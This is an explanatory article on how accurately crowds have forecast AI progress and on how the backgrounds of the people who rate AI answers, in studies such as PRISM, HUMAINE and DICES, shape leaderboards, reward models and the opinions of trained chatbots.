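Metaculus has also published its record on AI questions of every kind. On 64 yes-or-no questions scored in 2023, the community's median forecast had an average Brier score of 0.207, and a version that gives more weight to people with good records scored 0.182. Critics had called the site's performance "near chance". Its staff replied that a perfectly calibrated crowd would do worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time on questions this uncertain, so the score was compatible with good judgement. But the score is also compatible with many mediocre crowds, and 64 questions are too few to distinguish a good crowd from a mediocre one. On 88 questions that asked for a number or date, the community's error was 0.096 on a similar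 scale, compared with 0.172 for treating all outcomes as equally likely.

### A crowd that expected rapid progress

The 421 people who took AI Digest's survey of what would happen in 2025 were a very narrow group. They mostly came through the organisation's newsletter and its posts on X, and most had worked or studied in AI, usually for five years or less. Epoch AI, a research organisation that analysed the results with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, found that half of the respondents expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10 percent chance that it would lead to an extremely bad outcome.

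| Question about the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; 1 is a human baseline) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software problems) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
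| Americans who call technology the country's biggest problem | 2% | 0.6% |

This crowd did well on benchmarks, much better than the XPT had. Its task was easier because it was forecasting one year ahead instead of two or three. It also had more recent information. OpenAI's o3 model raised the best FrontierMath score from 2 to 24 percent around the time the survey opened.

The revenue forecast was much too low, although hardly anyone expects faster AI progress than these forecasters. Many of them reasoned that revenue would double or triple, as it had before, but it grew almost fivefold. The survey had also given them an outdated starting figure. A crowd of any makeup could have made both mistakes if given the same question.

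They also gave only a 30 percent chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse from medium to high, which it did. Many doubted a model could give a novice much practical help. Epoch AI mentions another study in which superforecasters and biology experts made a similar mistake, so three quite different groups underestimated the same thing.

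Narrowness is a more natural explanation for the error on the public opinion question than for the errors on the others. People who read a newsletter about AI may overestimate how much everyone else worries about technology. But even here, Epoch AI suspects that many respondents just picked a small round number.

In the survey, people who expected HLMI by 2030 made bolder benchmark forecasts than those who expected it later. The later group was slightly more accurate, but the difference was not statistically significant. Balancing the crowd between the two groups would have done little to improve its accuracy.

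AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* launched a second round of the survey, with questions on benchmarks, revenue and public opinion. Most of it can't be scored until the year ends. The partial evidence so far again includes forecasts that were too low, such as the LEAP public's median forecast for METR's task length.

### The open mathematics problem

The Millennium Prize solution that Todd reported came 28 years before ESPAI's median date of about 2054. But a median date leaves a 50 percent chance that the event happens earlier. A forecaster who assumes a constant yearly chance and puts the 50 percent point 30 years away gives a solution in the first two years a probability of about 4.5 percent. That forecast is roughly as poor as the XPT's on the Olympiad, although events with a 4.5 percent chance do sometimes happen.

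Questions about dates also have a selection problem, because they resolve early only if the event comes early. If an event has already happened, we know that a forecast of 2054 was too late, but we can't yet know that a forecast of 2027 was too early for something that will take until 2060. The date questions resolved so far will therefore exaggerate how often crowds are too cautious. Benchmark questions with a fixed deadline don't have this problem, so the XPT's results on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY are better evidence than either mathematics milestone.

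### Did every group miss in the same direction?

On the fixed-date AI questions in the XPT, the experts and the superforecasters both forecast too little progress. This limits what rebalancing the two groups could have achieved, because a weighted average of their forecasts always falls between them. With any weighting, the forecast chance of an Olympiad gold by 2025 would have been between 2.3 and 8.6 percent.

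The hydrogen forecasts can be used for a rough calculation with the identity. The two groups' medians were $3.00 and $4.00 below the true price, so their squared errors average 12.5. The spread between them is only 0.25, so a forecast halfway between them has a squared error of 12.25. Combining the groups removes 2 percent of the average squared error, and the rest remains because both groups forecast too low a price.

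Shared assumptions explain this pattern more simply than missing demographics do. People who differed in expertise, in when they expected HLMI and in how they joined still leaned the same way on several questions, and they often started from the same published trends. Forecasters within each group also disagreed widely. In a later LEAP survey, a quarter of the superforecasters expected AI to solve at least 60 percent of a set of very hard programming problems by 2030, far above the median forecasts, which the Forecasting Research Institute describes as low. The pool already included people with bolder expectations, but they had little influence on the median.

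A group that is missing altogether could have views outside the range of everyone present. Staff at the leading AI companies are the obvious candidates, because they were much less likely than others to join LEAP. In a comment on Steinhardt's post, one XPT participant described skipping the MMLU question after learning GPT-4's result months before the public did. The participant left the question blank because they knew the answer, which is a clear case of nonignorable selection. Including more people with inside knowledge would presumably improve short-run forecasts, if their employers let them take part.

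We can't separate the effects of knowledge and outlook using the existing scores. The XPT's experts knew more about AI than its superforecasters and were also far more likely to have ties to effective altruism, so either could explain why they were less surprised. AI Digest's respondents differed from the XPT's in age, beliefs and recruitment, but they also answered different questions more than two years later. The four AI results in the XPT are also not independent tests, because a single surprise, how quickly language models improved, could have produced them all.

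These comparisons also don't show whether women were more accurate than men, or Indian researchers more accurate than American ones. ESPAI may offer a way to find out. Its participants who studied in Asia expected HLMI earlier than the rest, and AI has since reached some of the survey's nearer-term milestones. The organisers could check whether the same people also gave earlier dates for those milestones, and whether including more of them would have made the crowd's forecasts more accurate.

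## Who rates AI answers, and how much does their background matter?

Ratings can't be checked against later events, so researchers compare ratings from different groups to test whether a narrow pool of raters matters.

### The people who supply the ratings

Some raters are contractors whom a developer pays to judge answers. OpenAI used only about 40 for InstructGPT, many of them Filipino or Bangladeshi. *Process for Adapting Language Models to Society (PALMS) with Values-Targeted Datasets* (Solaiman and Dennison, 2021) reports that the evaluators for another OpenAI project of that period were 74 percent White and 12 percent Asian, with nobody over 54. Figures for one project therefore can't be used to describe a company's raters in general.

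Google researchers have described some of their rater pools. In *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023) reported the gender, ethnicity, age and education of 252 contractors but withheld pay figures, citing privacy. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) reported the nationality, age and gender of 550 raters, and about 93 percent of the ratings came from Americans and English people. Both were research projects, so the contractors whose judgements train commercial models may differ from these raters.

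Researchers often use opt-in panels such as Prolific, whose members sign up and choose which paid studies to do. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) found that Prolific's members outside the United States and the United Kingdom are concentrated in Europe and North America. The team ran separate studies in 33 countries, each with a quota, to keep the countries with the most members from filling the sample. The 1,500 participants still skewed White, Western and educated, and all spoke English.

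Chatbot users supply ratings when they click a button such as the thumbs-up under an answer. These ratings leave out everyone who doesn't use the product and give frequent users more influence. In PRISM's survey, from late 2023, 7 percent of respondents used language models every day, 21 percent every week and 20 percent every month. If they all clicked equally often per visit, the daily users would supply about two-thirds of the clicks, although the weekly and monthly users outnumber them almost six to one. People may also be more likely to click when an answer delights or annoys them, in which case whether they rate an answer depends directly on the rating they would give it.

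Visitors to public ranking sites also rate AI answers. On Chatbot Arena, now called LMArena, a visitor types a prompt and gets answers from two unnamed models. The visitor then votes for one answer, for a tie or for "both are bad", and learns the models' names only afterwards, as *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) explains. The site had collected over 3 million votes by 2025, according to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), and many people cite its leaderboard as a measure of quality.

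Blind voting stops a famous name from influencing the vote, but it doesn't affect who visits the site. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) describes the voters as self-selected and anonymous, and Kirk and colleagues say the site's data come from a narrow community that mostly asks about coding and other practical tasks. Without the voters' ages or nationalities, an analyst can't weight the votes to match any population.

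### PRISM and the choice of participants

Kirk and colleagues designed the PRISM study to record who gave each rating. They recruited people born in 75 countries, including samples meant to match the British and American populations on age, ethnicity and gender. They asked each participant to hold six conversations with AI models: two on any subject, two about their values and two about something controversial. Up to four models answered the opening prompt of each conversation, and the participant scored each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which the software recorded as a number from 1 to 100. The study covered 21 models and 8,011 conversations.

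The team turned the scores into wins and losses between pairs of models and used those to rank the models. The ranking depended on who the participants were. Among Americans, Google's PaLM 2 came 4 places lower than in the overall ranking. A small Llama model came 7 places lower in Asia, and a small Mistral model came 7 places higher in Africa.

Some of these shifts are probably noise, because with 21 models and many groups to compare, a few large jumps would occur by chance. When Kirk and colleagues repeatedly drew 100 participants at random, the collective preference was spread fairly evenly over the top ten models, so a ranking from any one group of 100 is unreliable.

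The subject of the conversation also affected the ranking. A model called Zephyr did well on controversial subjects but not when people could choose any subject, and Claude 2 showed the opposite pattern. The makeup of a pool of raters can therefore also affect the ranking through the subjects they choose, because people from different backgrounds ask about different things. Women and non-binary people raised gender and LGBTQ+ issues more often than men did, and older people asked more often about elections and travel. The team tested for links between personal traits and topics and found that 11 percent were statistically significant, compared with about 1 percent expected by chance.

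OpenAI's GPT models ranked significantly lower in PRISM than in Chatbot Arena's data when the team analysed both in the same way. The participants' backgrounds may partly explain the difference, but so may the controversial prompts or PRISM's payments to participants.

Kirk and colleagues also tested what happens when some people choose a model for everyone. They drew small groups from the British and American samples, used each group's average ratings to pick a model, and checked how the rest of the population had rated that model. Larger groups usually made better choices. In the American sample, groups of 100 men chose models that suited the whole population less well than those chosen by mixed-sex groups of 100.

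Choices made by groups of 100 White Americans seemed to suit the population as a whole slightly better than choices made by representative groups, but they suited non-White participants less well. A developer who looked only at the average rating would prefer the all-White group and would not notice that a minority was worse off.

Even the most popular model among Americans was a participant's favourite only 45 percent of the times it appeared. It usually appeared alongside three others, so chance would give about 25 percent.

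### HUMAINE and age

Prolific has since run a much larger study, HUMAINE, with 23,404 participants in the United States and the United Kingdom. Petrova and colleagues, who work for Prolific and so have a commercial interest in careful sampling, recruited people from 22 groups defined by country and by age, ethnicity or politics. Each participant sent at least three messages to two unnamed models at once, then chose the better model or called a tie on five criteria. The study compared 28 models.

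A young Black Democrat belongs to three groups at once, so the analysis has to separate their effects. Petrova and colleagues used an extended version of the formula that turns preference data into scores. Each AI model has an overall score, plus an adjustment for every group to which the rater belongs:

advantage of A over B = (score of A − score of B) + (adjustments for A − adjustments for B) / √3

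Dividing by √3 keeps the combined effect of age, ethnicity and politics on the same scale as the effect of one trait. After fitting the formula, the team weighted the groups to match census data and compared each group's ranking with the overall ranking.

| Trait | Average difference between a model's rank in one group and its overall rank |
|---|---|
| Age | 2.8 places |
| Politics | 1.5 places |
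| Ethnicity | 1.3 places |

The French model Magistral Medium is the clearest example of the effect of age. Among people aged 18 to 34, it came first in the United States and second in the United Kingdom. Among people over 55, it came fifth in the United States and tenth in the United Kingdom, so a pool of young technology enthusiasts would have overrated it. But the rank of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which came first overall, improved with the age of the raters.

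But ranks can exaggerate how much people disagree. If 51 percent of younger raters and 49 percent of older raters prefer model A to model B, the two age groups rank the models in opposite order even though their preferences barely differ. Many of the lower-ranked models in HUMAINE were statistically indistinguishable, so small differences could move them several places.

Some groups also supplied little data. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) uses a later release of HUMAINE and counts votes among 15 of its models. The largest ethnic group cast 14,266 votes. The smallest cast 1,392, or about 13 for each of the 105 possible pairs of models. Petrova and colleagues' method guards against noise from sparse data by pulling each group's adjustments towards zero, but this can hide real differences.

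Raters declared a tie in 10 percent of comparisons when choosing an overall winner, but in 65 percent when judging trust, ethics and safety, which they found much harder to compare. Most raters had asked about topics such as health, sport or cooking, on which the two models may have been equally safe. Researchers studying safety ratings need conversations in which a model could give an unsafe answer.

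### DICES and safety ratings

DICES, a Google dataset, contains conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. *DICES Dataset* (2023) notes that most labelling projects use three to five raters per item. For one set of 350 conversations, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues recruited 123 Americans, balancing recruitment across age and ethnic groups, and had all of them rate every conversation. They later excluded 19 people for careless work, leaving 104. Each rater answered 16 questions about a reply, and a single "yes" to a safety problem counted as an unsafe rating from that person.

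In one conversation, a person suggests looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot offers to wait. Homan and colleagues report that 70 percent of Black raters called this conversation unsafe, compared with 36 percent of White raters. With only 23 Black and 25 White raters, the 95 percent interval for the gap runs from about 7 to 60 points. The researchers picked this conversation as an illustration, so it is not typical of the dataset.

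Across the whole dataset, race made much less difference. Homan and colleagues analysed 101,286 ratings of 1,340 conversations, some of them by raters in India, and found no clear effect of race alone or gender alone, but combinations of the two mattered more. East Asian women were less than half as likely as White men to call a conversation unsafe, while South Asian women were more likely than White raters of either sex to withhold a "safe" rating. These estimates rest on few people, since the dataset has only 24 East Asian and 46 South Asian raters, men and women combined. HUMAINE's formula can't detect such combined effects of race and gender, because it adds up the effects of a rater's traits and assumes that each works the same way for everyone.

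The analysis found a strong effect of age, but the paper is inconsistent about its direction. In the text, older raters gave fewer "safe" ratings, but in a figure caption, "unsafe" ratings fall with age. Race, gender, age, education and the phase of data collection together accounted for 28 percent of the variation in ratings. The phase made the largest difference, so personal traits alone accounted for less than 28 percent.

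Professional training may matter at least as much as background. Google's in-house safety experts also labelled the 350 conversations, and they disagreed with the majority of raters on 34 percent of them. In 30 percent of all conversations, the expert said unsafe and the majority said safe, while the reverse happened in only 4 percent. Rebalancing the raters by age or ethnicity would probably not close a gap that large.

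### Studies that find little effect

If background strongly influenced ratings, knowing a person's background should help predict their ratings. *Beyond Demographics* (Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 147,297 ratings by 2,614 Americans, who judged how intimate, offensive, polite, safe or positive texts were. The safety ratings came from DICES. The researchers trained a language model to predict each rating from the text alone, the text plus the rater's age, gender, race and education, or the text plus the rater's ID number.

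When the model had other ratings by the same people, adding their traits improved its predictions a little, and adding their ID numbers improved the predictions much more. For people whose ratings it didn't have, adding traits barely improved predictions over using the text alone.

The researchers suspected that the model was using the traits to identify individuals. If a dataset has only one Hispanic woman in her early forties with a college degree, that description identifies her as well as an ID number would. They therefore compared people who had a unique combination of traits with people who shared theirs with many others. The traits helped mostly with people whose combination was unique, so the model had learned the habits of individuals and very little about groups.

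This is good evidence against guessing a person's ratings from their demographics, but it doesn't show that groups agree on average. The DICES data come from only 104 raters, and the model had to learn about every combination of traits from some of them. The result may also depend on the dataset or the type of model. Orlikowski and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Fleisig and colleagues in which demographic traits predicted ratings better than ID numbers did.

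Other labelling studies find effects that are mostly small or inconsistent. In *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026), American annotators labelled social media posts about an election. On a scale from 0 to 1, the link between their ideology and the label "hate speech" had a strength of 0.17, and the link between party and the label "conspiracy" only 0.07. Republicans applied the hate speech label more often than other groups. *Who and What?* (2026) fitted two statistical models to annotations of the same texts by similar groups. Only about half of the effects appeared in both, and the study concludes that much of the variation comes from how individuals react to particular items.

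Taubenfeld and colleagues asked 550 raters about everyday dilemmas, such as whether a manager who fears layoffs should admit this to the team. Ten raters judged each of the 2,262 dilemmas. Each option either expressed a trait, such as empathy, or went against it. The table shows how often different groups chose the option that expressed the trait.

| Trait | Lowest and highest nationality | Lowest and highest age group | Women and men |
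|---|---|---|---|
| Assertiveness | 46%, 49% | 48%, 51% | 49%, 49% |
| Emotion regulation | 46%, 50% | 46%, 51% | 47%, 48% |
| Empathy | 42%, 42% | 41%, 47% | 41%, 43% |
| Impulsiveness | 41%, 43% | 41%, 43% | 42%, 42% |

The groups look very similar. The largest gap is 6 points, with people aged 18 to 34 choosing the empathetic option more often than older people. But the only nationality groups are the English, the Americans and everyone else, and "everyone else" supplied just 7 percent of the ratings. The study therefore can't show whether people in countries such as Nigeria or Indonesia would choose differently.

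### How both findings can hold

Suppose a population has two groups of equal size. 60 percent of group A and 40 percent of group B call a particular chatbot reply harmful. If a developer labels the reply by majority vote, the two groups will give it opposite labels.

Knowing someone's group is nevertheless almost useless for predicting that person's answer. Statisticians split the total variance into a part between groups and a part within them. For a yes-or-no answer with a share p saying yes, the variance is p(1 − p):

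total variance = 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25

variance within each group = 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24

variance between groups = 0.25 − 0.24 = 0.01

Group membership accounts for 4 percent of the variance (0.01 / 0.25), and the other 96 percent is disagreement among members of the same group. Someone who knew each rater's group could guess their answer correctly 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by tossing a coin. Even for the lynching conversation, race accounts for only about 12 percent of the variance among Black and White raters by the same calculation.

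Adding raters averages out disagreement within each group but not the difference between the groups. The next table shows the probability that a majority of randomly chosen raters from each group would call the reply harmful.

| Number of raters | From group A | From group B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 5 | 68% | 32% |
| 25 | 85% | 15% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% |

When an item has the usual three to five raters, its label depends heavily on which individuals are assigned to it, but with a hundred raters it depends almost entirely on the group they are drawn from. The makeup of the rater pool can therefore greatly affect a result based on thousands of ratings, such as a leaderboard, even if demographics barely predict any single rating.

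Opposite effects on different items can also cancel out. If 60 percent of group A and 40 percent of group B call one reply harmful, and the percentages are reversed for a second reply, both groups average 50 percent. The figures from Taubenfeld and colleagues are averages over hundreds of dilemmas per trait, so they would not show disagreements of this kind.

The size of a group difference also depends on how ambiguous the item is. In a study of sexism in tweets, *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025), 92 percent of the variance in labels came from differences between tweets, and the annotators' gender and age had no significant effect. Yet the odds that a Black annotator would label a tweet sexist were 5.5 times those for a White annotator. That ratio implies that Black annotators would label a tweet sexist 85 percent of the time if White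 annotators did so half the time, but 5 percent of the time if White annotators did so 1 percent of the time. A dataset will therefore show almost no effect of background if its cases are clear, though it may show a large one if they are borderline.

### Do the ratings reflect stable opinions?

Some of the variation within groups may be unrelated to people's values. People often answer questions when they have no opinion, or form one on the spot. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that this undermines much of the data used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which is training with a reward model. They looked for raters who contradicted themselves in PRISM and PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100.

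PRISM compared pairs of scores that the same person gave to nearly identical exchanges. In 20 percent of these pairs, the scores differed by at least 15 points. One participant scored the same friendly reply to "Hello" three times, at 10, 50 and 100. These scores may be less erratic than they look, because participants saw answers from several models together and may have scored the reply relative to the others.

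PluriHarms never showed anyone the same prompt twice, but it included three pairs of prompts that meant the same thing in different words. A person's two ratings for a pair differed by more than 15 points in 29 percent of cases, and by more than 30 points in 17 percent. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version.

The less consistent half of the PluriHarms raters also gave harm ratings that were 13 points lower on average than those of the more consistent half. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the highly inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful flipped for 18.6 percent of prompts.

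Removing the same number of people at random would also flip some close verdicts, so the figure doesn't mean that 18.6 percent of the original labels were wrong. Filtering for consistency could also favour strict raters over lenient ones, which would itself be a form of selection bias. A rater who gives every dangerous prompt 100 is perfectly consistent, while someone who uses the middle of the scale has more room to vary. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would produce better reward models.

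Unstable answers are a poor explanation for the differences between groups, because random answers make groups look more alike. Suppose 60 percent of group A and 40 percent of group B would call a reply harmful. If 30 percent of the people in each group tossed a coin instead, the shares would become 57 and 43 percent, and the gap would shrink from 20 points to 14. Inconsistent raters were more lenient, so they could create a false gap if one group had more of them. But Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained little or none of the variation in consistency.

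The results of Orlikowski and colleagues also suggest that ratings are not mostly noise. A rater's ID number helps a model predict that person's next rating, which it would not do if people answered at random. Individuals clearly have lasting habits, although a habit may be only a tendency to use the top of the scale.

Groups could also appear to have different values because they interpret the rating question differently. One rater may take "helpful" to mean informative, while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. If these interpretations vary between cultures or age groups, the groups will disagree consistently even if they want the same things from a chatbot. Consistency checks can't detect this, because each rater sticks to one meaning. Researchers would have to ask raters how they understood the question.

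### Drawing out lived experience

Most studies record raters' backgrounds on a form and assume that background influences the ratings. *Activating the Annotator* (Munir, Mothilal and Ahmed, 2026) tested whether people use their experience more when they are first asked about it. The 104 participants, all living in the United States or Canada, each rated ten ambiguous posts about immigration, religion or gender. About half had relevant personal experience, such as having migrated.

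Before rating the posts, 60 of the participants read about a contested situation, such as a town meeting on housing for migrants, and discussed it with a chatbot. The chatbot asked up to five short questions about their own connection to the subject. A language model then turned the conversation into a first-person account, which participants could reread while rating. The other 44 rated the posts without these steps.

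| Measure | Without the interview | With the interview |
|---|---|---|
| Average harm rating, from 1 to 5 | 2.78 | 3.12 |
| Ratings of "clearly harmful" | 9.5% | 17.3% |
| Ratings of "not harmful" | 23.2% | 17.3% |
| Spread of ratings (entropy, at most 2.32 bits) | 1.88 bits | 2.05 bits |
| Explanations that drew on the rater's own position or knowledge | 21% | 51% |

The interview raised harm ratings, but recruiting people with relevant experience had no detectable effect on the ratings, even though those people felt that the posts were more relevant to their lives. The interview changed the explanations most among people recruited for their lack of relevant experience, who often drew on something the recruiters had not asked about, such as their class or the region where they grew up.

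Participants may have given higher harm ratings because they guessed what the researchers wanted and rated accordingly. Munir and colleagues reply that this should have made participants agree more with each other, but they agreed less. That argument is helpful but not decisive, since people can respond to the same hint to different degrees. Carelessness is a less likely cause of the extra disagreement, because participants who had the interview did not write shorter explanations or spend less time on each post.

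The team wrote the posts to be read differently by people with different experiences, so the effect on ordinary data would probably be smaller. The team was also still adjusting the interview while it collected the immigration ratings, which came from more than half of the participants. A language model wrote the personal accounts, so some participants may have been influenced by the model's version of their lives.

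The interview's effect varied by subject, though each subject had only six to ten posts. For posts about religion, the average harm rating rose from 2.53 to 3.33. For posts about gender, the average barely changed, from 2.94 to 2.88, but the spread of ratings increased more than for any other subject because the interview led some people to raise their ratings and others to lower them.

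## Does the makeup of the rater pool carry through to the trained model?

A reward model gets no information about who made each choice, so it combines raters' differing tastes into a single score for each answer.

### How a majority can become unanimous

Suppose 80 percent of raters prefer answer A nine times in ten, and the other 20 percent prefer answer B nine times in ten. A's share of the comparisons is

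0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74

Under the Bradley-Terry model, the standard formula for turning scores into preferences, the best-fitting gap between the two answers' scores, r_A − r_B, is ln(0.74/0.26), or about 1.05. If training only maximised the score, the language model would give answer A every time, even though B won 26 percent of the comparisons.

In practice, developers also penalise the model for moving too far from the base model, the version they started with. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, give the formula for the model that this process aims at. For two answers, it reduces to

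odds of A after training = odds of A before training × e^(β × (r_A − r_B))

where β controls how strongly training follows the scores. The table applies the formula to a base model that gives A and B equally often.

| Raters who favour A | A's share of comparisons | A's share of answers if β = 1 | A's share of answers if β = 5 | A's share with no penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | undetermined |
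| 55% | 54% | 54% | 69% | 100% |
| 60% | 58% | 58% | 83% | 100% |
| 80% | 74% | 74% | 99.5% | 100% |

When β is 1, the trained model gives each answer as often as the raters chose it. A higher β increases the majority's lead, and a lower β reduces it. If the two groups are the same size, both answers get the same score and training leaves the base model's preference unchanged.

The makeup of the pool therefore matters most when the groups disagree and are similar in size. With β at 5, increasing the share of raters who favour A from 45 to 55 percent would raise A's share of the answers from 31 to 69 percent. If both groups preferred A, the model would not favour B, whatever the mix of raters.

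The result also depends on how often the base model gave each answer before training. A base model that gave B 90 percent of the time would still give B 76 percent of the time after training on the 80 percent majority with β at 1. With β at 5, it would give A 95 percent of the time.

### When most people's first choice loses

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that a reward model fitted to pooled comparisons ranks answers by their Borda count, a rule from voting theory. An answer's Borda count is the average probability that it beats another answer. With only two answers, the one that wins most comparisons gets the higher score, but with three or more, the top score can go to an answer that most raters would not have picked. The proof assumes unlimited data, pairs chosen at random and a reward model that can give any answer any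 score.

Suppose a chatbot can answer a medical question directly, answer with a caveat, or refuse. Sixty percent of raters prefer the direct answer, then the caveated one, then the refusal. The other 40 percent prefer the caveated answer, then the refusal, then the direct answer.

| | Against direct answer | Against caveated answer | Against refusal | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
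| Caveated answer | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Refusal | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The caveated answer gets the highest score, although 60 percent of raters prefer the direct one to both alternatives. This may be a good outcome, since nobody ranks the caveated answer last. But the result depends on the refusal being among the options, because without it the direct answer would win by 60 to 40. The result also depends on the rater pool, because the direct answer would get the highest score if more than two-thirds of raters favoured it.

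Raters can also exploit the rule. If the 60 percent pretended to prefer a refusal to the caveated answer, the caveated answer's average would drop to 40 percent and the direct answer would win.

Comparisons also don't record how strongly raters prefer one answer to another. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot for college applicants, most of whom come from high-income families. Most users would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so training makes the chatbot mention it less. Suppose 80 percent of users have high incomes and each loses 1 point of benefit when the chatbot mentions the grant, while each of the others gains 20. Mentioning it then brings an average benefit of 0.2 × 20 − 0.8 × 1 = 3.2 points, but loses 80 percent of the comparisons. Recruiting more low-income raters would reverse the result only if they became a majority.

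Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method using only such comparisons can always recover the average benefit. The pooled ranking does match that average in simpler cases, such as when people's tastes vary around the average in the same way for every answer. Giving more weight to strong preferences could let a small group of extremists determine the result.

The researchers also tested pooling on preference data from Anthropic, the developer of Claude. Raters had chosen the more helpful answer in half of the comparisons and the less harmful one in the other half. The researchers then used prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. A reward model trained on the helpfulness data scored the harmful answer above a safe one for 52 percent of the prompts, compared with 4 percent for a model trained on the harmlessness data. For a model trained on both, the figure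 was 25 percent, close to the midpoint. Mixing conflicting judgements therefore affected the scores, but the two halves of the data differed in the raters' instructions, not in who the raters were.

### Whose opinions did earlier models resemble?

The first studies of real chatbots examined whether the trained models reflected their raters. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) put 1,498 questions from Pew surveys to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs. It compared the probabilities each model gave to the possible answers with the answers of 60 groups of Americans. A similarity score of 1 meant a perfect match.

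The base models were closest to people with lower incomes and moderate views. OpenAI's models trained on human feedback were closer to liberal, wealthy and well-educated people.

| Group | Similarity to davinci (base model) | Similarity to text-davinci-003 (trained on feedback) |
|---|---|---|
| Income under $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 |
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 |
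| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 |

The order of the income groups reversed, but the model trained on feedback was less like all four groups. One reason is that it usually gave a single answer more than 99 percent probability, while real groups are divided. For example, it gave approval of Joe Biden a probability above 99 percent. This is consistent with training that amplifies the majority's view, though other parts of the training could also make a model overconfident.

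Santurkar and colleagues noticed that these groups resembled the raters OpenAI described for InstructGPT, many of whom were young and had degrees. Almost none of those raters were over 65, and the models represented that age group poorly. But the researchers warned that these parallels don't establish a link between the raters and the models' views, because OpenAI had not disclosed who rated answers for its commercial models. AI21's feedback-trained model still resembled the base models, so training on feedback doesn't always produce the same shift.

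Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues at Anthropic (2023) extended the comparison to other countries in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, using 2,556 questions from international surveys by Pew and the World Values Survey. Anthropic's model gave answers closest to public opinion in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. The model's raters were mostly North American, and their demographics roughly matched the US census. A rater pool that represents Americans well can therefore still be too narrow to represent the world.

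But this study also has evidence against the raters as the main cause. The amount of training on human feedback had no strong effect on whose opinions the model resembled. Most of the text used in pretraining, when a model first learns to predict text, was in English, which alone might have made the model lean towards Western opinion. Anthropic had also trained the model on written principles that encouraged it to consider perspectives from outside the United States. These may have reduced the Western lean but did not remove it.

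### What changed at each stage of training?

Ryan, Held and Yang (2024), in *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*, compared versions of the same models from different stages of training. The next table shows, in percentage points of similarity, how much closer Meta's Llama 2 was to US opinion than to opinion in three other countries. A negative number means Llama 2 was closer to the other country's opinion.

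| Country | Base model | Chat model |
|---|---|---|
| Jordan | 0.3 | 4.5 |
| China | 1.4 | 3.1 |
| Nigeria | −2.5 | 3.5 |

The gap with Germany and Australia hardly changed. Meta trained Llama 2 Chat first on example answers and then on human ratings, but did not release the version in between, so the shift could have come from the examples, the ratings, or both.

Three other chat models moved in a similar direction, although their preference data came from GPT-4 instead of human raters. Human raters may still have influenced these models indirectly, since GPT-4 itself had learned from human feedback. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) suggests that any AI judge could pass a habit from its own answers to the next model through its ratings, with no human involved. This is a hypothesis, and the size of any such effect is unknown.

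Ryan and colleagues also found a large gap between groups of speakers before the models were trained on any preference data. They asked models to guess the secret word in a game from transcripts of the players' conversations. Training the Mistral model on example answers raised its accuracy by 29 points for American speakers, 20 for Nigerian speakers and 15 for Indian speakers. Later training on preferences had much smaller effects.

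A skewed reward model doesn't always produce a skewed chatbot either. Ryan and colleagues used a reward model called Starling to score answers to 554 questions about countries, such as which has the best flag. Its ranking of about 20 countries had a correlation of 0.93 with the one Americans gave in a 2017 Gallup poll. But the language model trained with Starling did not adopt this ranking and stayed close to its base model. The researchers think the training prompts lacked questions of this kind, so Starling's scores could not affect how the model answered them.

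### The same raters with different base models

Surveys of newer models face the same difficulty identifying causes. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (2026) compares GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two other models with people in 13 countries, using 101 questions from the World Values Survey. In 2025, Zhang and colleagues found that 21 leading models varied much less in their preferences than 15,000 people in five countries did. Comparisons like these can measure resemblance or a lack of variety, but it is hard to trace either to a particular rater pool, because a finished model has been shaped by pretraining, examples, written guidelines and perhaps several reward models, each with its own raters.

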